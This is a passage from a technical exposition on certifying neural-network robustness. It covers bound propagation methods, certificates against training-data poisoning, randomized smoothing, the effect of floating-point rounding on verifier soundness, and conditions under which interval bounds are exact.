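The residual width of 3 arises because the lower bound is 2 too low and the upper bound is 1 too high. Only the error in the lower bound can prevent the verifier from certifying a "positive" decision. If the verifier keeps the same preset range but uses v as its lower line, as CROWN does on [-1, 3], the bounds become [2, 3]. They still don't meet, but the lower bound is exact and the certificate succeeds. The relevant measure is therefore the shortfall, the amount by which the lower bound on the margin falls below the actual margin at ε =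 0. The shortfall is 2 with the original lower line and 0 with v.

Control engineers often describe an activation function by a fixed, general property, such as that the graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1 through the origin. This holds for every input v, but at v = 1 it allows any value from 0 to 1, while tanh(1) is about 0.76. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that such descriptions can be conservative on a bounded range. They instead use quadratic inequalities fitted to the given range, and prove each one by writing an expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative.

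Even these fitted inequalities leave a gap between the bounds on tanh. The proof needs polynomials, so it replaces tanh with a polynomial that has a known error limit. Each inequality must hold for every value within that limit of the polynomial, so at any single v the permitted region is at least twice the limit wide.

Constraints that stay the same for every perturbation size can still be exact at a point. The ReLU output y = max(0, v) satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y - v) = 0 for every v, and once v is known, these constraints allow only one value of y. Whether the bounds meet at zero perturbation depends on whether the constraints allow more than one output for a single known input.

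If an outdated range causes the gap, recomputing the range for the current box closes it. At (1, 0) this gives l = u = 1 for both neurons, and the bounds meet at 2. Splitting the input box won't help, because the box is already a single point.

### Uncertain weights

So far, we have treated the network's weights as fixed numbers. Data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training data, changes the weights that training produces. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) bounds what a network could predict if an attacker had changed up to n training examples in each batch. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval for every weight during training.

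The intervals start with zero width, since the initial weights are known. For each batch, the method bounds the gradient over all weights in the current intervals and all allowed changes to the data. If α is the learning rate and the gradient for some weight lies in [g_L, g_U], the weight's interval [θ_L, θ_U] becomes

[θ_L - α·g_U, θ_U - α·g_L].

After the last batch, the intervals contain the weights that training would have reached on any allowed version of the data. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extend the method to deleted and replaced training examples. They specify that the order of the data, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate must stay the same.

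To certify a prediction, the verifier applies interval arithmetic layer by layer, using these weight intervals in place of single weights. The prediction holds for every possible version of the network if the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

Suppose poisoning could have changed each output weight in the example network from 1 to any value between 0.9 and 1.1. On the input (1, 0), the hidden neurons still return 1 each, so y lies in [1.8, 2.2]. Linear relaxation gave the same bounds at ε = 0.1, but here the input is a single point. If the two weights can vary independently, some possible network returns 1.8 and another returns 2.2, so the width of the interval is real uncertainty about the model and a tighter relaxation can't reduce it. With weights from 0.65 to 1.35, y lies in [1.3, 2.7]. Some of the possible networks then classify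 the input as negative, so refusing the certificate is correct.

In practice, though, part of the width is still an error of the method. If every attack that raises one output weight lowers the other by the same amount, y is always 2, but the weight intervals omit this connection and give [1.8, 2.2]. Many such connections are lost when the method bounds training. When the attacker can delete n examples, the method picks the worst n for each weight separately, although a real attacker has to delete the same n examples for all weights.

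The update rule also loosens the bounds, because an interval can never get narrower. Suppose a single weight θ has gradient θ - c, so training pulls it towards c, and α = 0.01. One poisoned batch could have moved the weight by up to d, and the next 100 batches are clean. The real difference shrinks by 1% per step, to about 0.37d. The interval grows by 1% per step, to about 2.7d, because the rule combines the lowest weight with the highest gradient, and these never occur together.

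Sosnin and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. They also formulate the whole training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This keeps the dependencies between weights, but such problems are NP-hard in general. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes that earlier certificates of this kind were incomplete because they used relaxations and presents a sound and complete method for standard training procedures.

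Bayesian neural networks place a probability distribution over each weight, so each draw of the weights gives a different network. Suppose the two output weights of the example are independent and normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Certifying the output for all weights within two standard deviations of the mean gives y in [1.6, 2.4] at (1, 0). About 91% of draws have both weights within those limits, and no finite limits cover every possible draw.

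However, a Bayesian network's decision is usually based on an average over the distribution, which is one definite number for each input (exactly 2 in the example). *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) computes bounds on this average, so any gap between them at a single input is relaxation error, not model uncertainty. The gap can arise because the hidden values are random even when the input is known, so the relaxation of each later layer has to hold over a range of values. With normally distributed weights, that range is infinite and a single bounding line would be far too loose, so *BNN-DP* uses bounds made of several linear pieces.

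### Bounds iterated without end

Xie and Alanwar construct a contracting LSTM with specific weights. Its IBP box is a point at ε = 0, but settles at a width of at least 0.94 for every positive ε. The construction shows where this jump comes from.

The LSTM carries two numbers from step to step. Its gates are constant, and each step comes very close to the following: multiply the state by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (-0.6, 0.6), add half the input to both numbers, and apply tanh twice. The matrix rotates the state and shrinks its length by a factor of about 0.85, so the true state stays small when the inputs are small. IBP works with the absolute values of the matrix, whose rows sum to 1.2. A box of radius r therefore becomes a box of radius

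tanh(tanh(1.2r + 0.5ε)).

At ε = 0, r starts at 0 and stays there. For any positive ε, r becomes positive at the first step. Since tanh(r) is almost equal to r for small r, r then grows by about 20% per step until tanh flattens out and r stops at about 0.47, which gives the width of 0.94. With a smaller ε, the box only takes longer to reach that width. With ε = 10^-8, Xie and Alanwar ran IBP for 400 steps and got a box 0.9433 wide, while 2,000 random input sequences produced states that differed by less than 4 × 10^-8 in each coordinate.

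The jump appears only in the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. After ten steps the radius is about 13ε, which goes to zero as ε does. The box takes 39 steps to reach half its limiting width at ε = 10^-4, 90 steps at 10^-8 and 140 steps at 10^-12.

The bounds in a certificate for sequences of unlimited length can also differ at ε = 0. Xie and Alanwar trained networks to classify film reviews and tested what happens when the review follows a passage of neutral text repeated many times. For GRUs, a relative of the LSTM, their program searches for a box of states that the network stays inside under further repetitions. In three training runs, the median lower bound on the margin at ε = 0 was -14.9, -15.9 and -14.5. Some spread is expected because the network's output depends on the number of repetitions. But in the first run the bound was typically 19.6 below the network's actual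 margins on the texts it covered, so most of the spread came from the method.

The same trade-off appears in a family of models that includes Mamba. One certificate covers every number of repetitions, from none to infinitely many, so its bounds must contain the results of all those runs even at ε = 0. It certified at most 0.5% of the reviews for any model trained without certification in mind. A narrower certificate that covers only the infinite case certified 84% to 93.5% of the reviews at ε = 10^-8.

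### What can still be certified

Let m be the network's margin on an input and s the shortfall at ε = 0. With fixed lines or fixed weight intervals and interval arithmetic, enlarging the input box never improves the bound. The lower bound on the margin is therefore at most m - s for every ε, so an input with a margin of s or less cannot be certified at any radius.

The shortfall varies between inputs and can affect one class much more than the other. With the preset range [-1, 3] and the lower line 0, the lower bound on y is 0 everywhere, so the verifier can't certify "positive" for any input. The upper bound is 1.5·x1 + 1.5. On (-0.5, 0) this is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1.4, so the verifier certifies "negative". On (0, 0) it is 1.5, so the verifier can't certify "negative", although the network's output is 0, well below the threshold.

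For a poisoned model, the uncertifiable inputs form a band around the decision boundary. Sosnin and colleagues plot this band for a small network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. Allowing five flipped labels per batch made the band about as wide as allowing small changes to the features of 200 examples. The certificates can still be useful. In an experiment on retinal scans, the researchers trained a network further to recognize a new disease category, assuming an attacker could flip some labels in each batch of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before this training until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch.

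With weight intervals, a plot of certified accuracy against ε can therefore start below ordinary accuracy even when the code is correct. The gap at ε = 0 is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly but the method cannot certify, either because different training data could have changed the prediction or because the bounds are too loose.

### Getting a prediction from bounds that stay apart

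The interval [0, 3] contains values on both sides of 1.4, so the bounds alone don't determine a decision. The simplest remedy is to run the network normally in a separate forward pass. On (1, 0) this returns 2 and "positive", and it takes less computation than computing the bounds. It can't contradict a certificate, because sound bounds contain the network's output, so a decision that holds across the bounds is also the network's decision.

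Abstract Gradient Training returns the ordinarily trained weights together with the intervals around them, so the prediction can come from the ordinarily trained network. But that network was trained on the data as received, which may already be poisoned. If the certificate fails, the prediction has no guarantee against poisoning. If it succeeds, and the allowed changes include those that would undo the attack, a network trained on the clean data would have made the same prediction.

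Taking the midpoint of the bounds is less reliable. The midpoint of [0, 3] is 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1.4 and so gives the right decision, but by luck. If the threshold were 1.6, the network's output of 2 would still give "positive", while the midpoint would give "negative". The midpoint equals the network's output only when the lower bound is as far below the output as the upper bound is above it. The midpoint also depends on the verifier's settings. With v as the lower line, the bounds for the same network and input are [2, 3], so the midpoint is 2.5. Its only advantage is that its error is at most half the residual width. That may be useful to someone who has only the bounds and needs a number, but anyone who can run the network has no reason to use it.

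For classification, it is more honest to report the set of labels that might win. This set contains every class whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. If class A scores in [2, 5], B in [3, 4] and C in [0, 1.5], the highest lower bound is B's 3, so C can't win and the set is {A, B}. The set always contains the network's prediction, and with weight intervals it contains the prediction of every network with weights in those intervals. Leaving ties aside, it has one member exactly when the certificate succeeds. It may not contain the correct label, because the network may be wrong. With the preset range, the set for the earlier example is {positive, negative}, which is correct but not useful because it rules out neither label.

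The remaining option is to abstain whenever the certificate fails. This makes sense when the gap between the bounds is real, because the training data then leave the answer open. When the gap is an artefact of the bounding method, abstaining can distort a system's behaviour. With the lower line 0, the system in the example would abstain on every input that the network classifies as "positive" and answer only "negative". Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the network never classifies an input as "positive".

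### Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the layers altogether. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the ordinary network, called the base classifier, on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. The rule "most common class under noise" is itself a classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, give the standard guarantee. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the top class has probability p above 1/2, the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within a distance of

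σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, not the largest change in any coordinate.

The smoothed classifier can disagree with the original network even on an unperturbed input. On (0.69, 0), the example network returns 1.38 and classifies the input as "negative". With σ = 1, it classifies about 59% of noisy copies as "positive", because large changes to x2 in either direction raise the output. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "positive", with a certified radius of about 0.23. That certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier, but the original network makes a different decision. Sound bounds on the original network could be too loose to certify any decision at this input, but they could never certify "positive".

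Smoothing has a similar shortfall because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. The method instead estimates p by sampling and uses a lower confidence limit. At 99.9% confidence, the top class needs roughly 55% of the votes for that limit to exceed 1/2 with 1,000 samples, and about 50.5% with 100,000. An input whose top class gets a smaller share receives no certificate, and any certificate issued holds only with high probability. Sampling is also slow. Park and colleagues cite a standard procedure that used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and took about 110 seconds per image on one graphics card.

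It is therefore unsafe to run the base classifier once and attach the smoothed classifier's radius, because this would combine one classifier's answer with another's guarantee. To get an answer from a single pass, Park and colleagues train a surrogate network to predict the smoothed class probabilities. They then have to show that its answer matches that of the smoothed classifier they certified. On separate calibration data, they measure how far the surrogate tends to overestimate, and they subtract a fixed allowance from its top probability. If the result is still above 1/2, then with high probability the surrogate's chosen class has more than half of the noisy votes and is therefore also the smoothed classifier's answer. The method's certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, but its probability guarantee holds only on average over inputs that resemble the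 calibration data, not for each input.

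## Rounding error and the value the deployed network returns

The guarantees so far treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round most results to a fixed number of digits. A single input can therefore have three different outputs. The real-arithmetic output is what the stored weights and input would give if every operation were exact. The verifier's output is the pair of bounds its program computes, with its own rounding. The deployed output is what the network returns in use, and it depends on the number format, the hardware and the order of the additions. Exactness at zero concerns only the real-arithmetic output, which bounds computed without rounding would equal at ε = 0.

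On the input (1, 0), every operation in the example network has an exact result, so all three outputs are 2. On (0.1, 0.2), the outputs differ slightly. Double precision, the standard 64-bit format, cannot store 0.1 or 0.2 exactly, and the exact sum of the two stored numbers is about 0.300000000000000017. The other hidden neuron receives a negative number and returns 0, so this sum is the real-arithmetic output. The sum lies halfway between two neighbouring numbers in the format, and the deployed network rounds it to the upper one, about 0.300000000000000044. A verifier that runs IBP in the same arithmetic rounds both of its bounds to that same number, so they meet just above the real-arithmetic output.

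### Outward rounding

Outward rounding prevents this error by rounding every lower bound down to a representable number and every upper bound up. Tsao and Talbot give the rules in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. To add [l, u] and [l', u'], the verifier computes l + l' rounded down and u + u' rounded up. To multiply them, it rounds the smallest of the four endpoint products down and the largest up. ReLU needs no rounding because it returns either its input or 0.

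Each interval then contains the exact result of its operation, so the induction over layers still works and the final bounds contain the real-arithmetic output. At ε = 0, the bounds on (0.1, 0.2) are about 0.299999999999999989 and 0.300000000000000044, so they are no longer equal. They differ by 2^-54, or about 5.6 × 10^-17, which is harmless when the threshold is 1.4. In a larger network, each inexact operation can add another such gap, and later layers can amplify earlier gaps. The gaps also grow with the size of the numbers. Double-precision numbers near 1 are about 10^-16 apart, but those just above 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15) are 2 apart.

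A program that can't control the rounding direction can round to nearest and then move each end of the interval out to the next representable number. This is sound, but it widens the interval even when the operation was exact. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which checks a stability property of dynamical systems, uses this method. Its verifier accepts a candidate only on outward-rounded bounds, but it may reject one using ordinary arithmetic, since a mistaken rejection can't create a false proof.

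Outward rounding can be slow or unavailable. According to Tsao and Talbot, the verifier PyRAT rounds outward on ordinary processors but not on graphics cards, where its library offers no control over rounding. They ran PyRAT and three other established verifiers on nine benchmark problems, with attacks switched off and a limit of five minutes per problem. On a graphics card, PyRAT returned "safe" for two networks for which other tools found counterexamples. On an ordinary processor it returned no wrong "safe" verdicts, but it finished only one of the nine problems. The verifier αβ-CROWN also returned wrong "safe" verdicts, although it had made no errors on the same benchmark in its competition set-up, which includes attacks. The experiment doesn't separate rounding from other bugs, so rounding may not explain every wrong verdict.

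### One sum in two orders

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors. The deployed network's errors may differ because it may add the same numbers in a different order.

The exact value of 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 is 1, but double precision can't store the result of the first addition, 2^53 + 1. The nearest values it can store are 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, so outward rounding gives the interval [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and subtracting 2^53 leaves [0, 2]. A network that adds in the same order with the usual rounding gets 2^53 at the first step, because ties go to the neighbour whose binary significand ends in 0. It then subtracts 2^53 and returns 0.

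Now suppose the verifier computes 2^53 - 2^53 first and then adds 1. Both steps are exact, so outward rounding changes nothing and the verifier returns [1, 1]. Both bounds equal the real-arithmetic output, as exactness at zero requires. But the network adds from left to right and still returns 0, which lies outside the bounds.

A difference in number format has the same effect. The sum 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, the 32-bit format in which many networks run. A verifier that works in double precision can therefore compute bounds that exclude the output of a single-precision network, even if both add in the same order.

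Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this distinction to define two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the real-arithmetic output despite the verifier's own rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can return. One input may have several such outputs, because graphics cards split a sum among many parallel units, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, can vary between runs. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't make it practically sound, because it would still bound the real-arithmetic output.

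### What holds for zero-length input intervals

Szász and colleagues prove their results for a sum of representable constants, each given to the verifier as a zero-length interval. Neural networks contain such sums, so any failure on the sums also applies to networks. The deployment environment determines the number format, the rounding mode and the possible orders of addition.

Their positive result has two parts. First, outward-rounded interval arithmetic contains the real-arithmetic sum, whatever order the verifier adds the terms in. Second, if the verifier also uses the deployment's number format and follows the order that produces the lowest deployed result, its lower bound is no higher than any deployed result. Likewise, if it follows the order that produces the highest deployed result, its upper bound is no lower than any deployed result.

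The proof fixes the order of addition. Suppose two intervals contain the two values that the deployed network adds next. Rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger, so the sum of the lower ends, rounded down, is at most the network's rounded sum, and the sum of the upper ends, rounded up, is at least the network's rounded sum. The interval computed in any given order therefore contains the deployed result for that order. If the deployed network always adds in one known order, a verifier that uses the same order is practically sound.

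The negative result is that, in any environment that allows every order of summation and uses standard floating-point arithmetic (IEEE 754) with a fixed rounding mode, there is a sum and an order for which the verifier's interval misses a possible deployed result. The proof uses (1 + 1) + 2^53. Every step is exact, so the verifier returns a zero-width interval at 2^53 + 2. A network that adds the 1s to 2^53 one at a time, rounding to nearest, loses each 1 and returns 2^53.

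To use the lowest possible result, a verifier would have to find the order of addition that produces it. Adding the largest numbers first does not always work. With 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, rounding to nearest gives 2^53 + 6 when the largest number comes first and 2^53 + 4 when it comes last. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the orders that give the lowest and highest results is NP-hard, as a closely related problem about rounding error is.

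Linear relaxation doesn't avoid the problem. A sum of constants has no dependencies to track, so CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic. Some zonotope methods, which also track how neurons depend on the input, add an extra error term at each step, but the same positive and negative results apply to them. For example, a network that adds nine 1s to 2^53 one at a time returns 2^53, while a verifier that adds the 1s first gets a lower bound above 2^53, even after the extra widening. Szász and colleagues also built networks for which every verifier they tested gave a wrong result.

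### Numerical trouble at very small ε

Very small boxes can cause errors in the verifier. The chord slope that linear relaxation uses for smooth activations is 0/0 at zero width, and its computed value becomes unreliable before the width reaches zero. For example, on an interval of width 10^-7 just above 0, a sigmoid's values at the two endpoints differ by about 2.5 × 10^-8. Single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10^-8 apart, so the computed difference is either 0 or 6 × 10^-8, and the computed slope is 0 or about 0.6 instead of 0.25.

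A common safeguard replaces any width below a threshold, such as 10^-6, with the threshold. At zero width this gives a flat line through the correct point, so the bounds stay exact. But for widths between zero and the threshold, the slope is too small, and a chord meant as an upper bound ends below the function at u. The error is at most a quarter of the threshold times the true slope, but even an error this small breaks soundness. For an increasing activation, the two constants that IBP uses, σ(l) rounded down and σ(u) rounded up, are a safer fallback.

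Rounding can also push the lower bound above the upper one. At ε = 0 the two bounds should be equal, but a program may group the additions differently when computing each. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the lower bound comes from the first sum and the upper bound from the second, the lower bound is larger.

Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, searches for inputs that violate the desired property. If the bounds cross, JET treats the set of candidates as empty and declares the network safe. This is valid because JET rounds outward, which can't make bounds cross by itself. In a solver with ordinary rounding, rounding error could make the bounds cross, and the same rule could then declare an unsafe network safe.

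When a computed lower bound exceeds the upper bound, swapping them hides the problem, since the swapped interval may still miss the true value. It is better to refuse a certificate, as *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* does after an overflow or an invalid interval operation. Tests that compare the bounds with the ordinary prediction at ε = 0 need a small tolerance, scaled to the largest numbers that occur inside the network.

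Rounding can erase a very small ε. In single precision, 1 - 10^-8 and 1 + 10^-8 both round to 1, so a verifier that builds its input box in that format checks a single point but reports a radius of 10^-8. Rounding the ends of the box outward prevents this. The mistake matters less if the network also takes single-precision inputs, because 1 is the only single-precision number within 10^-8 of 1.

### A certificate for floating-point execution

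In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tests how often rounding in the deployed network invalidates a real certificate. The certification method computes a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the margin can change per unit of straight-line distance in the input, rather than propagating boxes. It certifies a prediction when the margin exceeds Lε. Since L is a worst case over all inputs, the certificate usually has slack, which might be enough to absorb rounding errors.

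A certificate proved in real arithmetic isn't always enough to guarantee what the deployed network returns, because the network rounds. Murray took a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code has a formal proof of correctness, and found inputs that it certified even though the single-precision network classified a nearby input differently. These failures occurred at radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no failures among the certified test images for three normally trained networks. But when an adversary had chosen the weights to amplify rounding errors, the search found counterexamples to 24 of 9,549 certificates for images of handwritten digits, in a network with 98.33% accuracy. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor concern at these radii for a network from a trusted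 source, but a real-arithmetic certificate isn't enough if the source is untrusted.

A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore bounds the rounding error separately. The bound goes through the network layer by layer, multiplying the error so far by roughly the most that the layer can stretch a vector and then adding the layer's own rounding error. Let E(ε) be the resulting limit on the error in the margin at any input within distance ε of x, and let m be the margin that the deployed network returns at x. The real-arithmetic margin at x is at least m - E(0). Within distance ε it can fall by at most Lε, and the deployed margin there can be lower by another E(ε). The certificate therefore requires

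m - Lε - E(0) - E(ε) > 0.

At ε = 0 this condition becomes m > 2E(0), so an input with a smaller margin gets no certificate even without a perturbation. Running the network once gives its prediction, and the condition guarantees that another run, which may add the numbers in a different order, gives the same one.

Interval arithmetic can't guarantee a bound for every order of summation because it counts only the rounding in the order it uses. Murray relies on a classical error bound that holds for every order because it grows with the sum of the absolute values of the terms. For (1 + 1) + 2^53, that bound allows an error of slightly more than 2, which is enough to include 2^53, the result that interval arithmetic misses. The bound can be wider than necessary, though. For 2^53 + 1 - 2^53, it allows an error of about 4 and gives roughly [-3, 5], while interval arithmetic in left-to-right order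 gives [0, 2].

The theorem assumes rounding to nearest, standard treatment of very small numbers, and weights and inputs that the format can represent. The activation must not round, which allows ReLU but excludes sigmoid and tanh. The certifier also has to check that no number overflows. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq for one fixed order of addition, and the classical bound extends it to other orders. The program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The theory doesn't yet cover fused operations or specialised low-precision hardware.

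In single precision, accounting for rounding lowered the share of certified test images from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are much larger vectors relative to the certified radius, so they produce larger rounding errors. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since a network of the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on a handwriting task. Measuring the network's actual deviation from a double-precision run before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. In double precision the rounding terms removed no certificates, and in 16-bit precision the method certified nothing.

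Murray also ran an implementation of DeepPoly that adds a rounding term for each product. Even with settings that undercounted single-precision rounding, this implementation kept only 1.3% to 70.0% of its real-arithmetic certified accuracy on four of five image tasks. Murray's method kept at least 76.6% on all five. DeepPoly's rounding terms compound through the network's depth and width, while Murray's method adds a single error term to the margin.

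### Bounds that meet at the deployed output

If the number format, rounding rule and order of additions are fixed, interval arithmetic can bound the deployed output directly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, round both ends of each interval to nearest, as the network rounds its own values. At a single point, both ends go through the same operations as the network, so the bounds meet at the deployed output. For 2^53 + 1 - 2^53, evaluated from left to right, the bounds are [0, 0], which is exact for the deployed network but excludes the real-arithmetic output of 1. On larger boxes, the bounds still contain every deployed output because rounding to nearest preserves order.

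Hwang and colleagues prove that this kind of interval arithmetic can give exact bounds on whole regions for suitable networks. For any real-valued function with its values rounded to the number format, there is a floating-point network for which interval analysis returns the exact minimum and maximum of the rounded function on every box with coordinates between -1 and 1. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, provided the program returns the representable number closest to the activation's true value. The corresponding theorems for real numbers give only approximate bounds. Exact bounds are possible here because a box contains finitely many floating-point inputs.

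The theorem implies that for any classifier that is robust on a given set of inputs, there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions on that set and that interval analysis can prove robust. It doesn't show that training would find such a network. The proof assumes that numbers are added from left to right, so the guarantee may fail on hardware that adds in another order.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and proofs in Lean

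With fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions does not affect the sum. It stores every number as a whole multiple of one fixed step, so it adds integers, which is exact as long as the results fit. With enough digits, 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 is 1 in any order. Multiplications still round, but by a limited amount that a verifier can include in its bounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness. This approach requires a known range for every intermediate value, to rule out overflow, and the deployed network has to be the fixed-point version that the verifier analysed.

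The verifier's theory or code may also contain a mistake. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. TorchLean runs, trains and verifies a network using a single graph of operations, so the verifier can't accidentally analyse a faulty export. Its proof that IBP is sound goes through this graph node by node. TorchLean also defines single-precision arithmetic bit by bit in Lean. It includes proofs that its intervals contain the corresponding real-number results, and that each basic operation returns the exact result, rounded, provided that no value overflows or becomes undefined.

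These proofs don't cover the physical hardware. George and colleagues explicitly assume that the processor's single-precision arithmetic matches their definition and that the graphics-card routines compute what they should, including the order in which they add. The bit-level arithmetic is also very slow. One step of a test on a neural controller took TorchLean about 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic, compared with about 0.015 seconds for ordinary Python code.

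On 30 robustness problems for handwritten digits, TorchLean's IBP certified none and its version of CROWN certified 6. An external α-CROWN program produced bounds for 13, but TorchLean accepts such bounds only after recomputing them in Lean. For speed, the Lean checks on these problems used the computer's built-in floating-point numbers, and Lean can't prove anything about those numbers without further assumptions.

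## When the bounds equal the true range over a whole region

At ε = 0.1, IBP put the example network's output in [1.6, 2.4], while linear relaxation returned the true range, [1.8, 2.2]. The results differ because the two methods treat neurons that share an input differently. This affects the bounds only when ε is positive, since both methods are exact at ε = 0 in real arithmetic.

### The shared-input problem

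The simplest case of loose bounds is x - x, which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as independent and returns [-1, 1], as Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) point out in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) builds ReLU networks from simple operations, such as adding two numbers, multiplying by a constant and applying a ReLU. IBP computes the exact set of results on a box for every operation except copying, which turns x into the pair (x, x). If x lies in [0, 1], the possible pairs form the diagonal of a square. The smallest box containing the diagonal is the whole square, so IBP also includes impossible pairs such as (0, 1), and a later addition or subtraction can turn these into impossible outputs.

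A network that uses each value only once has exact IBP bounds on every box, because any two numbers that meet at an addition depend on different inputs. The box lets those inputs vary independently, so every combination of the two numbers can occur. Ordinary networks use each input many times, since every neuron in the first hidden layer takes every input. Their IBP bounds can still be exact, but only if the copies of an input don't need conflicting values to reach the bounds.

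### The sign condition for exact IBP bounds

In a network with two linear layers and no activation between them, the output is W2·W1·x. If every input coordinate can move by up to ε, the true radius of each output is ε times the corresponding row sum of |W2·W1|. IBP applies its radius rule once per layer, so it uses the row sums of |W2|·|W1| instead. Mao and colleagues show that the IBP interval and the true range have the same centre, so any error is in the radius.

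Input j reaches output i along one path through each hidden neuron k, and that path multiplies it by W2_ik·W1_kj. For this pair, the true radius uses the absolute value of the sum of the paths, while IBP uses the sum of their absolute values:

|Σ_k W2_ik·W1_kj| ≤ Σ_k |W2_ik·W1_kj|.

The two sides are equal exactly when no two paths have opposite signs. IBP is therefore exact on every box if and only if, for each input and output, all nonzero paths between them have the same sign. Mao and colleagues call a network that meets this condition propagation invariant.

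The example network violates this condition. While both ReLUs are active, the rows of W1 are (1, 1) and (1, -1), and W2 is (1, 1). The two paths from x1 both have weight 1. The paths from x2 have weights 1 and -1, which cancel in the network, but IBP adds their absolute values to get 2. The true radius is therefore 2ε and the IBP radius is 4ε. Any other nonzero output weights a and b would also violate the condition, because the paths from x1 would have weights a and b, those from x2 would have weights a and -b, and one of these pairs must have opposite signs.

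If no weight is negative, every path is nonnegative and the condition holds. Even unstable ReLUs then cause no error, because raising an input can never lower any neuron. Every neuron therefore takes its smallest value at the corner of the box where all inputs are smallest, and its largest value at the opposite corner. IBP's lower and upper bounds are the values from running the network on these two corners. The constants b can have any sign.

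The condition allows negative weights, because the signs of two negative weights on the same path cancel, but it is still very restrictive. Suppose no weight is zero, and consider any two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron. Four entries of W2·W1 connect the inputs to the outputs, and under the condition each entry has the same sign as the product of the two weights on its path through the neuron. Each of the neuron's four weights lies on two of the four paths, so the product of the four signs is positive and any three determine the fourth. With d inputs and d outputs, this leaves only 2d - 1 of the d² signs free, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. Pushing a network towards such weights lowers its accuracy.

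### Why stable neurons cause no error

Linear relaxation gives exact bounds for linear layers, whatever the signs of their weights, because backward substitution adds the signed contributions of all paths from an input before taking the absolute value.

When every ReLU is stable on the box, the method replaces each one with exactly the function it computes there, so the bounds are exact on the whole box.

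The verifier also has to prove from its own intervals that the neurons are stable. If they all are, backward substitution will prove it. The first hidden layer computes affine functions of the input, so its intervals are exact and show that its ReLUs are stable. The second hidden layer then also computes known affine functions of the input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. IBP intervals can be too wide to prove that a stable neuron is stable.

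How often the condition holds depends on the box. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and perturbation sizes that researchers usually study. At that rate, a network with 10,000 neurons would still have about 100 unstable ones.

### The example with unstable neurons

In the example, both hidden neurons receive values between 1 - 2ε and 1 + 2ε. They are stable, and linear relaxation is exact, up to ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.6, x1 ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and x2 from -0.6 to 0.6, so both neurons' inputs lie in [-0.2, 2.2] and the neurons are unstable.

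| ε | True range | Linear relaxation | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.6, 2.4] |
| 0.5 | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | [0, 4] |
| 0.6 | [0.8, 3.2] | [0.8, 3.3] | [0, 4.4] |

IBP loses accuracy here for the same reason as at ε = 0.1.

For the lower bound, linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with its input v, because the positive side of the input interval is longer. The sum is then 2·x1, which is at least 0.8. This bound is exact even though both neurons are unstable, because the output is lowest at (0.4, 0), where both neurons receive 0.4 and each ReLU equals v.

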